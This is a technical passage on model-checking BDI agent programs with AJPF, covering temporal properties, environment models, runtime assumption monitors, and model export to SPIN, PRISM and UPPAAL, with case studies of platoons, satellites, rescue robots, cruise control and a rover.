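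The formula is stricter than the English requirement. It begins with "always", so the condition applies afresh at every moment when the agent has the goal, and an agreement the agent has since lost does not count. This would catch the error in the earlier example, where a leader revokes its agreement just before the lane change. But it could cause a false alarm, because the action operator refers to the last action and stays true until the agent performs another. Suppose f3 has an agreement and issues the lane-change command, but the leader revokes the agreement while f3 waits for the manoeuvre to finish. The last action is still the lane change and the agent no longer believes it has an agreement, so AJPF would report a violation even though the agent followed the rules. An engineer who adds revocation to the environment model would have to allow for this.

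The liveness property for joining is longer:

□ ( G join ∧ ¬B changed_lane ∧ □ ( intends to send request → ◇ B agreement ) ) → ◇ D change_lane

The inner □ expresses the condition that the leader eventually answers requests with an agreement. The outer □ limits the property to runs in which the agent keeps its goal throughout and never believes it has already changed lane.

For leaving the platoon, one of the properties is

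□ ( G leave ∧ ¬B leave_agreement ) → □ ¬D speed_controller(0)

If the agent wants to leave throughout the run but never believes it has permission, it never switches its speed control to manual. The safety requirement behind this formula also concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead, which the formula omits. Kamali and colleagues rely on the leader to send its agreement only after the vehicle has reported the increased spacing, and checking the follower's agent alone cannot establish that the leader does so.

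A property of this form constrains only the runs in which permission never arrives. If the environment model always grants permission eventually, there are no such runs, and the property holds whatever the agent does. The robot study *Safe-ROS* (2025) illustrates a similar risk in recent use of AJPF. Its Gwendolen agent has a single plan, which stops the robot when an obstacle is too close, and the property is

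`[] (B(agilex_agent,too_close) -> <> B(agilex_agent,stopped))`

where `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually". The original requirement was to stop immediately, which AJPF cannot express. The environment code printed in the study generates only one perception, "stopped", at random. With that code alone, the agent would never believe that an obstacle is too close, and the property would hold without its plan ever running.

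### What has to be trusted

According to Luckcuck and colleagues, a benefit of AJPF is that it checks the code the agent will run in operation. They qualify this in a footnote, because Gwendolen executes as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, whereas AJPF verifies the agent's source code. The check therefore covers the plans as the interpreter executes them, but not the virtual machine, operating system and processor on the vehicle. It also does not cover the code that connects the agent to its sensors, which the environment model replaces during the check.

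Nobody needs to prove that the interpreter follows the official definition of Gwendolen if the same interpreter also runs on the vehicle, because AJPF then examines the agent together with any interpreter mistakes that affect its behaviour. If a team checks its agent with an AIL interpreter but deploys it with another one, it has to trust that the two behave alike. Teams may be tempted to do this because the standard interpreters for BDI languages are often faster, easier to use and more up to date. Dennis, Fisher and Webster compare the choice between interpreters to the choice between two C compilers. For GOAL, Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of the published definition in their 2011 study. They had not proved the two equivalent, but expected that a proof would be feasible.

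JPF must imitate an ordinary virtual machine correctly and explore every branch. The shortcuts that speed it up carry some risk because people place them by hand. If a programmer sets JPF to ignore data that influences the agent, JPF will treat two different states as the same and may skip the behaviour that follows from one of them.

Users must also trust the part of AJPF that checks temporal properties. JPF stopped supporting temporal logic when NASA released it as open source, and by default it looks only for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions. AJPF's developers therefore wrote their own translation from formulas to automata and their own search, both adapted from published algorithms. They tested the result against well-known pitfalls, but Dennis, Fisher and Webster concede that its correctness is much less assured than that of SPIN, which has been developed for decades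 and is widely used. This is one of their reasons for exporting AJPF's graph of states to other model checkers.

### Why AJPF is slow

The number of states is only part of the explanation. The 2011 study compared three checks of the same property, on a program in which two robots collect and burn rubbish:

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
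| AgentSpeak translated for JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

SPIN processed about 5,000 states per second, while AJPF needed more than a second for each state. JPF changed between the second and third checks, so those two times are not strictly comparable, but that change cannot explain so large a gap between AJPF and SPIN. A single transition in AJPF can be a whole reasoning cycle, in which the interpreter matches plans, evaluates guards and updates tables. This Java code runs on a virtual machine that itself runs on another virtual machine. Even the check with the block, which visited only 11 states, executed about a million bytecode instructions.

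For the block, AJPF was about a hundred times faster than JPF because both tools had to run an agent interpreter and only AJPF had shortcuts designed for it. Kamali and colleagues put AJPF at least ten times slower than JPF, but they presumably have in mind JPF checking an ordinary Java program, which has no interpreter to run.

The property being checked also affects how much time and memory verification takes. For a program that coordinates four satellites, Dennis, Fisher and Webster found that a short property took about 11 minutes to check and one with four extra conditions took about 22. Most of the increase came from the additional propositions, which AJPF has to test after every reasoning step. When they added a fifth condition, AJPF ran out of memory for its call stack while building the automaton. Engineers usually have many small properties to check, and AJPF explores the program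 from the beginning for each one.

The main difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, as the 2011 study found with simple auctions and task-sharing protocols. Complexity within a single agent can have a similar effect. Checking the platoon agent took about 20 minutes for most properties and 12 hours for some. Kamali and colleagues then added two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a recoverable delay and one to dissolve the platoon otherwise. With both in the program, AJPF could not verify any property.

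### Other ways to check agent programs

As an alternative to AJPF, Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk (2010), in *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, search an agent program's executions without a general-purpose checker. Their tool for GOAL uses the language's own interpreter to generate each successor state, and adds a translation from temporal properties to Büchi automata and a record of the states already visited. Using GOAL's interpreter removes one layer of virtual machine and the need to rebuild GOAL with the AIL and trust that the copy matches the original. According to the 2011 study, the same group found that the agent checkers built on existing model checkers were all similarly slow, including AJPF and a comparable system in Maude, a language for executable logical definitions.

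AJPF has the advantage when several languages are involved, because it can check a single system with agents written in the BDI languages Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL, using the same kind of property for each. But researchers have continued to work on checkers for particular languages. For example, *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) concerns a specification language derived from GOAL for safe autonomous decision-making.

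Brahms is a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and NASA has used it to model teams of astronauts and robots. For a long time, Brahms models could only be simulated, because the language lacked the exact mathematical definition that formal verification requires. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues set out to write that definition. In *Formal verification of astronaut-rover teams for planetary surface operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) then modelled a rover that has to respond to astronauts' activities, translated the model automatically into SPIN's input language and checked it against the mission's requirements.

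This route has SPIN's speed, and it can include the astronauts, who have no code to check. But automatic translation guarantees at most that SPIN's input matches the Brahms model. If a different program controls the real rover, someone still has to establish trace inclusion between that program and the model.

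## Modelling the agent's surroundings and testing that model

While AJPF checks an agent program, the environment model supplies every perception and message the agent receives. AJPF checks the program against all the inputs this model can produce and no others, so whoever writes the model decides how much the result covers.

In a later paper with the same title as Fisher and colleagues' *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis illustrates this with a robot whose agent has only two plans. One stops the robot if the agent believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows the path if the agent believes there is a path. The property to be verified is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The agent can receive four possible inputs: an obstacle, a path, both or neither. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the mistake appears only when the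 agent receives both, because the robot then follows the path instead of stopping. Verification would miss this mistake if the environment model never reported an obstacle and a path together. Mistakes like this, in which a program mishandles several events at once, are typical of those this method finds.

### Open and structured environments

An open environment allows inputs to occur in any combination and order. Whenever the agent is due new information, the environment model picks a combination at random, and JPF later goes back to try all the others. Some combinations include false information, such as a report that a lane change is complete when the vehicle has not moved. Others could come only from an attacker, such as an agreement that the leader never sent. The agent program must satisfy the property under all of them. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption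 Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, call such a model an unstructured abstraction.

A structured environment supplies only the inputs that an engineer considers plausible. Suppose a cruise-control agent has four yes/no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. An open environment has 16 combinations to try each time the agent acts. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once removes four of them. Assuming also that the driver accelerates only when it is safe removes two more, leaving ten. Over five actions, the open environment gives about a million possible sequences and the structured one gives 100,000.

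The saving depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues point out that if the cruise control software crashes when both pedals are down, a check in the structured environment would still succeed, but the software would crash as soon as a real driver pressed both. Dennis and colleagues included the contradictory inputs when they checked their own cruise control. They note that a faulty sensor could also report both pedals at once, so it is debatable whether the combination is unrealistic.

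Even an open environment model contains assumptions. When Dennis and colleagues checked the software of a group of satellites, they assumed for simplicity that reasoning takes no time, so their environment model changed the inputs only when the agent acted. The search therefore did not cover inputs that arrive between two internal steps of a plan. They also took the list of possible messages from the code of the other satellites, so the model left out corrupted messages and malicious senders.

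### Beliefs in place of facts

A safety property usually has the form □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Checking it requires a model of the world in which bad things can happen. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □ B ¬bad, which concerns only the agent's beliefs. Similarly, they replace a liveness property ◇ good with ◇ B good.

They word the safety version as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is strictly □ ¬B bad. An agent with no information either way satisfies this formula but not □ B ¬bad. AJPF's belief operator accepts only simple facts, so users can write only the first version. An agent that never forms any beliefs about danger would satisfy it, so a useful set of properties also has to cover what the agent does when it believes that danger is present.

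Some conclusions about the real world still need assumptions. An engineer could build these into the code of the environment model, but then a reader would have to study that code to find out what the proof depends on. Dennis and colleagues prefer to write each assumption as a formula:

1. AJPF shows that the agent satisfies a property φ in an open environment.
2. The engineers state an assumption ψ about the real surroundings.
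3. They prove by logic alone that φ and ψ together imply the conclusion they want.

If the engineers later revise ψ, they have to repeat only the third step, which is much cheaper than running AJPF again.

### The rescue robot

In their simplest case, a robot searches a three-by-three grid of squares for a person buried under rubble after an earthquake. The robot's goal is to be able to leave, which it can do only when it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Its plans send it to an unchecked square. If it sees no one there, it records the square as empty and moves on.

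The agent cannot determine on its own whether there is a person in its square, so it relies on a sensor. The environment model therefore has two possible outputs each time, "human" or "no human". It does not track the person's position, and the sensor can report someone in a square at one moment and nobody there at the next.

In this environment, AJPF verified that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes one of the two conditions:

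□ ( B can_leave → ( B found ∨ B area_empty ) )

It also verified that a robot that never believes it sees a person eventually believes it has visited every square:

□ ¬B human → ( ◇ B at(0,0) ∧ ◇ B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇ B at(2,2) )

Neither formula mentions where the person really is. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
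- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the person is in square (2,1). If the robot ever believes it sees someone, then by the premise about the sensor it is in the person's square and has found them. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the property about visiting every square, it eventually believes it is in (2,1), and by the premise about movement it is there. The person is there too, so by the premise about the sensor the robot believes it sees someone, which is a contradiction. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine-square grid.

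The proof fails without the premise that the person stays still, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. The premise about movement is also stronger than it looks. In the published program, the robot adds the belief that it is in the next square just before it issues the command to move there, so its belief is briefly wrong even if its motors work perfectly. A reader can notice this because the premise is written out.

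When the search robot finds someone, it sends the position to a second robot, which lifts the rubble. AJPF checked each robot separately, showing that the searcher eventually sends the message if it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter eventually believes the person is free if it receives the message. If every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free.

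Dennis and colleagues also tried a more realistic lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensor reports that the rubble is clear. In an open environment that report may never come, so one cannot prove that the lifter will ever believe the person is free. AJPF could still verify that a lifter that believes there is a person at some position eventually either intends to free the person or believes the person is free. One can prove the stronger result, that the lifter eventually believes the person is free, by assuming that a lifter with this intention eventually believes the rubble is clear.

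### What openness costs and what it finds

The satellite software was a harder test, since its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if one breaks. Dennis and colleagues varied which inputs the environment model could produce when they checked a single satellite:

| Possible inputs | States | Time |
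|---|---|---|
| Reports about plans and position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, and one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| The same, and any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The properties differ across the three rows, but the trend is clear. In the last row, AJPF verified only that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. In the middle row, it verified that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, on the premises that plans work and that the spare fuel line solves the problem. Dennis and colleagues could not extend this result to all three thrusters. Each premise makes the formula longer, and adding the premises for the other two thrusters made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

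The search also found that the agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that breaks after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre, or for one that reports a fault again after a successful repair. The team had already tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and on physical test satellites. These tests had not revealed the gaps, which appear only when information changes very quickly.

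### When a sensor or a message is wrong

An open environment already includes wrong inputs, so a belief-level result remains true when a sensor fails, but the agent's beliefs no longer match the world. For example, a forged message from the platoon leader could make the follower's agent believe that it has an agreement. The agent would still satisfy the property that it never starts a lane change without believing it has an agreement, even though no vehicle has made room. The only remaining protection would be the human driver, who performs the lane change and may see that there is no gap.

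Even so, the result is useful because it narrows down what else has to be right. In their cruise control case, Dennis and colleagues built on an existing proof that cars do not collide if they follow certain rules about distance and acceleration. Their agent had extra goals, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left-hand lane after overtaking. AJPF verified that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is at a safe distance. Together, the two results mean that the extra goals do not interfere with the rule on accelerating, provided that the car measures its distance correctly and the software calculates the safe distance correctly.

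No real sensor is always correct, so a theorem that assumes one is gives no assurance. Manufacturers can more plausibly state how often a sensor is correct. Dennis and colleagues would therefore like to prove probabilistic results, for instance that if sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time. They had made a first attempt to link AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, but left such results for later work.

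### The environment model for the platoon

For the platoon, Kamali and colleagues used a structured environment because they judged random inputs infeasible. The environment consists of two automata. One simulates communications; for example, it receives the follower's request to join and sends back an agreement. The other simulates the vehicle and everything around it. It receives commands such as "change lane" and returns the perceptions a real vehicle would produce.

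Both started out as timed automata, but AJPF cannot handle clocks. Kamali and colleagues therefore removed the timing conditions, so that "the message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". This only adds behaviours, so an agent property that holds with the untimed automata also holds with the timed ones. The property may still fail with a real radio and a real car, because the timed automata may omit things that happen on the road. Restricting the inputs to plausible ones removes behaviours, and no theorem in the study covers that step. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not establish that the agent code is correct for completely unanticipated input. They suggest that, with more computing power, one could gradually relax the assumptions about the input and check the agent in increasingly unlikely situations.

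The final environment model includes failed lane changes, because a human driver performs them and can make mistakes, but it excludes communication failures. Kamali and colleagues justify the exclusion by saying that a platoon with unreliable communication dissolves, which stops all joining and leaving. But the procedure for dissolving the platoon is one of the two procedures missing from the verified program, so the assumption that messages arrive relies on a safeguard that the proof does not cover.

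They give two different figures for how long the agent checks take. They first report around 20 minutes with this environment model. In their conclusion, they mention 12 hours for some agent properties, "as we have seen", although they have not given such a time before. They do not explain the difference, and the longer figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The difference matters to anyone who wants to relax the assumptions, because a 20-minute check leaves room for several more yes/no inputs, while a 12-hour check leaves very little.

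### The failed lane change

In the first environment model for the platoon, the agent's command to change lane was always followed by a report that the change had succeeded. Leaving out failures was a serious omission. The agent program then lacked the plans it needed for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not detect this because no run it examined contained a failure.

Such an omission is easy to miss because the joining plan that pauses until the agent believes the lane change is complete works every time in an environment where the agent always receives that belief. If the driver gives up halfway, the agent never receives it and, without a further plan, keeps waiting.

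Kamali and colleagues found the problem in simulation. They used TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator, to simulate the road and vehicles, and ran the feedback controllers in MATLAB. They then corrected the environment model so that lane changes could fail, and improved the agent.

With the satellites, an exhaustive search had found mistakes that simulation missed. Here, simulation found mistakes that model checking had missed. A model checker examines every combination of the events in the environment model, but no other events. A simulator examines only a few combinations, but they may include events that nobody thought to model. Kamali and colleagues therefore treat simulation as a test of the environment model as well as of the agent. They also test with physical vehicles, using Jaguar outdoor rovers.

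These tests also have limits. A simulator is itself a model, so it can expose a failed lane change only if lane changes can fail in it. Small rovers test the radio and the controllers in real conditions, but they reveal little about how drivers behave on a motorway. The assumptions also have to hold for as long as people drive the vehicle, but testing normally ends when it goes into use.

### One description for both the check and the monitor

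Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, propose to keep testing the assumptions after the vehicle is on the road. They use a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports any event that breaks a stated assumption. They generate both the monitor and the environment model from a single description, written as a trace expression, because the two might express different assumptions if an engineer wrote them separately.

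A trace expression describes a set of traces. The events in these traces are the arrival of a belief from the sensors, the removal of one, and the agent's actions. The simplest expressions specify one event and what may follow it. Operators combine two expressions so that either may apply, both may apply at once, or their events may interleave in any order. A filter applies an expression to certain events and ignores the rest. An expression can also refer to itself and so describe runs that never end.

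The monitor stores an expression for everything that may still happen. When an event occurs, the monitor checks whether this expression permits it. If so, the monitor replaces the expression with one for what may happen after that event. If not, it reports an error.

For the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, the expression in the later version of the work has three states:

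| Current beliefs | Permitted changes | Forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Safe" arrives | "Driver accelerates" arrives |
| "Safe" only | "Driver accelerates" arrives, or "safe" disappears | None |
| Both | "Driver accelerates" disappears | "Safe" disappears |

The last row makes the assumption stronger than its English wording. If the car in front brakes while the driver is accelerating, the belief "safe" disappears and the monitor reports a violation, even though it was safe when the driver pressed the pedal. The assumption therefore restricts the surrounding traffic as well as the driver.

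A translator produces the environment model by listing all the sets of beliefs that the assumptions permit. It then generates Java code that picks one of these sets at random each time the agent acts or sleeps, and JPF explores every possible pick. After AJPF has verified the agent in this environment, engineers connect the same agent to a simulator or a real vehicle, with the monitor running alongside.

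The translation can introduce mistakes. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues printed in 2018 keeps a set only if it contains exactly one of two events that exclude each other. Taken literally, this would rule out a driver with no foot on either pedal, which the trace expression allows, and would leave four combinations for the cruise control instead of ten. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a one-way rule that avoids the problem. Both versions leave for future work a proof that the generated environment behaves as the trace expression specifies. Without that proof, a run that satisfies the monitor could be missing from the check.

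### The cruise control experiments

The agent in these experiments tries to reach the speed limit and stay there. It accelerates if it believes this is safe and the driver is not using the pedals, and it brakes when the belief "safe" disappears. The property is

□ ( B safe → □ ◇ ( B safe ∨ B braking ) )

Once the agent has believed that it is safe, it must therefore keep returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or that it is braking. The condition at the start excludes runs in which the agent never believes it is safe, because only losing that belief triggers the braking plan.

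Ferrando and colleagues checked this property in three versions of the work:

| Version | Open environment | Structured environment |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, short paper | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| 2018, full paper | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

In 2018 Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the time to about a quarter. The rows are not directly comparable because the number of states in the open environment changed between versions and the 2021 version used a different pair of assumptions. In each version, they also generated an environment from a trace expression without any assumptions. It gave exactly as many states as the open environment they had written by hand, which is some evidence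 that the translation works.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent to show what can go wrong. The original agent ignores the accelerator when it believes acceleration is unsafe, and it brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is trying to accelerate. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override the driver in this way, so the team removed both restrictions. The property now fails in the open environment, since a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. AJPF still verifies the property in the structured environment, because the driver there never accelerates in unsafe conditions.

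When the researchers ran the new agent in a motorway simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged an error as the unsafe acceleration happened and identified the event that broke the assumption. From then on, the car was in what they call an unverified state, where the result from AJPF no longer applied.

For the 2021 version, Ferrando and colleagues designed a small language for writing assumptions, because readers had found trace expressions hard to use. In this language, the two assumptions about the cruise control are

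`when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`

`car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit`

They explain the second assumption by saying that a car has to accelerate to reach the speed limit. But the assumption refers to the belief that the driver accelerates, and this agent is meant to reach the speed limit without the driver's help. The assumption therefore excludes the agent's normal operation from the check, and in use the monitor would report a violation each time a journey began that way. A reader can spot this problem because the language makes assumptions easy to read, but neither the translator nor AJPF can detect that an assumption is unreasonable.

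Sometimes a structured environment is the only option. Ferrando and colleagues also checked an agent that controls a simulated Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The rover patrols four points and operates a camera mast and a robotic arm. AJPF ran out of memory in an open environment. In an environment structured by assumptions such as "the mast is never both open and closed" and "the command to open the mast causes it to open", AJPF finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

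### After an assumption fails

The appropriate response to a violation depends on when it occurs. During testing, the developers can revise the assumption, generate a new environment model and rerun AJPF until the tests produce no more violations. For a system already in use, Louise Dennis lists three options: record the violation for later analysis, hand control to a human, or switch to a fail-safe mode. The paper does not discuss how to choose between them. If a vehicle is already accelerating towards another, recording the violation will not prevent a collision, and a human driver needs time to take over. A fail-safe mode may act fast enough, but it is also software, and the developers must verify it for exactly the situations that the original check left out.

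The monitor adds little delay. On average, it took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and about 0.68 milliseconds for the rover. The time per event did not grow as the run got longer in either case.

Violating an assumption can be harmless. A driver who briefly presses both pedals breaks an assumption, but the car may handle this well. Ferrando and colleagues do not try to separate harmless violations from dangerous ones. If a monitor hands over control at every violation, a badly chosen assumption could make the vehicle almost unusable.

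The system may be unsafe even when the monitor reports no violation, because the monitor receives the same beliefs as the agent, after the abstraction layer has processed the sensor data. If a sensor is stuck and keeps reporting that it is safe to accelerate, the monitor receives a sequence of events that the assumptions allow. Detecting the fault would require an independent source of information, such as a second sensor.

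Monitors are also poor at detecting that something has not happened. In one test, Ferrando and colleagues made the rover's mast fail to open after the agent had commanded it. The monitor did not report this at once, because it had received no event that violated the assumption. It raised an error only when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels, because the expression required the agent to believe that the mast was open before it issued that command. If the agent had waited for the mast to open instead, the monitor would not have reported an error.

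An assumption that something eventually happens is even harder to check at runtime, because no finite observation can refute it. The liveness property for joining the platoon relies on the assumption that the leader eventually answers requests with an agreement. Even after an hour without an answer, a monitor can only return "inconclusive", since the answer might still come. The monitor can detect a failure only if the assumption has a deadline, for example that the leader answers within 30 seconds.

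## Extracting a small model from the agent program

AJPF checks temporal properties on a Kripke structure, a small graph of numbered states, each labelled with the propositions true in it. If AJPF saves this graph instead of rebuilding it for every property, a faster tool can search it, and nobody has to write a model by hand. Dennis and colleagues, in their study of two-stage verification, credit this idea to Hunter, Raimondi, Rungta and Stocker, who used JPF to turn Brahms programs into models for SPIN.

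### One export for several properties

To export a graph, AJPF skips its own temporal check but still records the propositions. Each state then becomes a labelled line in SPIN's input language. Suppose that in state 12 the agent has an agreement and has not yet changed lane, and that state 13 or state 20 can follow. The line is roughly

`state12: agreement = true; change_lane = false; if :: goto state13 :: goto state20 fi`

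and SPIN tries both branches of the `if`. The published recipe sets the propositions one after another. Unless the exporter groups these assignments into a single step, SPIN will also examine half-updated states, in which one proposition has its new value and another still has its old one. This could cause a false alarm. It could also hide a failure of a property such as "eventually both are true". The printed example has only one proposition, so the problem does not arise there.

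Dennis and colleagues tested the export on the agent that coordinates four satellites. It assigns their positions and waits for replies, which may or may not arrive each time it acts. The simplest property is that the agent never believes something bad has happened. The others add conditions, for example that once the agent has informed satellite 1 of its position, the agent eventually believes that the satellite is holding that position.

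| Added conditions | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | SPIN checks it | Total with SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 5 | stack overflow | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

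For a single property, the export saves almost no time, because both methods have to build the graph and that takes nearly all the time. The exception is the last row, where SPIN, with a separate translator, took 24 seconds to complete a check that AJPF alone could not finish. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster), an earlier version of the study, found SPIN slightly faster on every property, for example 8 minutes 37 seconds against 9 minutes 22 seconds with four conditions. The later version does not explain the change, but the difference is small in both.

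Exporting a graph saves time mainly when the same graph is used for several properties. With AJPF alone, the first five properties take about 80 minutes in total, and the sixth produces no result. The graph for the sixth property contains every proposition that the other five need, so one export of about 22 minutes would be enough for all six. Based on the times in the table, SPIN would add only about a minute.

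Engineers have to choose the propositions before the export, so checking a property that involves any other belief requires a new run. A graph used to check several properties also has to be complete. When AJPF only checks that something eventually happens, it can abandon a branch as soon as the thing has happened, but it cannot take this shortcut when building a graph for general use. If the program is too large for AJPF to explore, there is no graph to export.

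The export may also complicate certification, because a certifier might require evidence that both AJPF and SPIN are trustworthy, and perhaps that they work correctly together. Dennis and colleagues consider the objection that the proof no longer applies directly to the program. They reply that AJPF's own temporal check already works on the graph rather than on the running program. This is a good reply as long as the exporter copies the graph exactly. The approach is still part of the method, and Dennis and Fisher devote a chapter of *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* to external model checkers.

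### Adding probabilities

PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, can calculate how likely a property is to hold, but it needs a probability on every arrow. JPF explores random choices without recording how likely each outcome is. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a Java class, `Choice`, in which the environment model's programmer lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In an ordinary run, the class picks one outcome at random with those probabilities. Under JPF, it makes the search try every outcome, and AJPF labels each arrow with its probability.

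Their example is the unmanned aircraft whose radar detects 90% of possible collisions. In the exported graph, one arrow with probability 0.9 leads to the case where the radar reports the danger, and another with probability 0.1 leads to the case where it does not. The question for PRISM is

`P=? [ □ ( P(collision) → ◇ A(ua, evade) ) ]`

or, in words, how likely it is that whenever a collision is perceptible, the aircraft eventually takes evasive action. The answer is 0.9.

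This figure equals the reliability of the radar. The match confirms that the agent adds no failures of its own and is some evidence that the translation works. The figure applies to a single encounter. Over ten independent encounters, the probability that the aircraft evades every time would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The earlier version of the study has a more informative example, in which the aircraft also had to take off under air traffic control and its navigation system could instruct it to land or change heading. Dennis and colleagues found that the probability of evasive action when a collision was perceptible fell to 30%, because the aircraft might land or turn instead. Nobody could have worked out this figure from the radar's specification. The later version uses a different complex case, with 22 plans divided between the aircraft and air traffic control, and the probability is again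 90%.

As with SPIN, AJPF took most of the time. For the largest aircraft program, AJPF built a graph of 408 states in 19 seconds, and PRISM checked it in 1.3 seconds. When AJPF checked a similar property of the same program without probabilities, it needed only 343 states and 13 seconds. Abandoning branches early would explain at least part of the difference.

Another way to obtain a PRISM model is to translate the text of the agent program without running it. Izzo, Qu and Veres designed a simplified BDI language for this purpose in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018). The language treats goals as beliefs. It also advances every active plan in each reasoning cycle, so the model does not need to track a queue. The programmer describes the likely behaviour of the environment in the same document as the agent program. The translation takes tens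 of milliseconds. For a mine-hunting boat with ten plans, it produced a model with 270,268 states. PRISM built this model in 38 seconds and then took about 2 seconds to calculate that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.64.

Translating the agent program into a model is far faster than exploring the program with AJPF, but the result depends on the translator being correct. Izzo and colleagues prove that an agent in their language can always be modelled as a Markov decision process, which is a graph with both probabilities and free choices, but they do not prove that their translator produces the right one. AJPF obtains its graph by running the code, so it does not need a separate account of what the code means.

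### From 1,396 states to 34

The platoon study needs a smaller model of the agent because UPPAAL has to examine several vehicles together. AJPF's graph for the follower's agent has 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions, so three such agents could be in up to 2.7 billion combinations of states, not counting clocks. Most of the detail is irrelevant to the rest of the system, since the leader receives only the agent's messages and the vehicle receives only its commands. Kamali and colleagues therefore reduce the agent to an input-output automaton, which keeps what the agent receives and sends and omits its internal beliefs and intentions.

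The agent has 28 beliefs, 14 actions and messages, and 12 goals. Of the beliefs, actions and messages, 22 count as input or output. The algorithm has three steps:

1. **Strip internal data.** Delete the internal beliefs and intentions from every state, and turn what remains into plain propositions.
2. **Remove empty states.** If a state has no propositions left, delete it and connect each of its predecessors directly to each of its successors.
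3. **Merge duplicates.** If two states have the same propositions and the same successors, keep one of them and redirect the other's incoming arrows to it.

Here is a toy graph of a joining agent with six states:

| State | Contents in AJPF | After stripping | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intention to join | Empty | 1 |
| 1 | Intention to join, request sent | Request | 2 |
| 2 | Intention to wait for the leader | Empty | 2, 3 or 4 |
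| 3 | Agreement received | Agreement | 5 |
| 4 | Agreement received, another intention in the queue | Agreement | 5 |
| 5 | Lane-change command given | Change lane | 5 |

States 0 and 2 are empty after stripping. State 0 has no predecessor, so the algorithm just deletes it, and state 1 becomes the start. (The published algorithm does not keep track of the starting state, so someone has to mark the new one.) When the algorithm deletes state 2, it connects state 1 directly to states 3 and 4. Both of these carry the label "agreement" and lead only to state 5, so the algorithm merges them. Three states remain:

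`request --> agreement --> change lane`

In the real graph, 650 of the 1,396 states were empty. Removing them and merging duplicates left 174 states and 519 transitions. Kamali and colleagues added two more reduction functions, leaving 89 states and 560 transitions. Repeating the functions until the number of states stopped falling left 34 states. Three agents of this size have at most 39,304 combinations of states.

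Kamali and colleagues expected at least 22 states, because the procedures run one after another and involve separate sets of events. The final automaton has 34 states, which is plausibly close to that minimum. However, this comparison checks only the size, and an automaton can also become small by losing behaviour.

### Which reductions are safe

Testing the reductions requires a definition of when two states behave alike. *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (Groote and Wijs, 2016) uses stuttering equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if they have the same label and each can match every move of the other. A match may take several steps, provided that all the states along the way are equivalent to the one it started from. Repeating a label ("stuttering") therefore makes no difference, which suits AJPF because its property language has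 no operator for "at the next step".

In its basic form, the definition ignores endless loops through states with the same label. To account for them, Groote and Wijs add a state with its own label and draw an arrow to it from every state on such a loop. A state that can loop forever is then no longer equivalent to one that cannot. With this addition, equivalent states satisfy the same properties in AJPF's language.

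Merging duplicates is safe by this definition. If two states have the same label and the same successors, every move from one has a matching single step from the other. Every sequence of labels through one is also possible through the other, so merging them neither adds nor removes behaviour.

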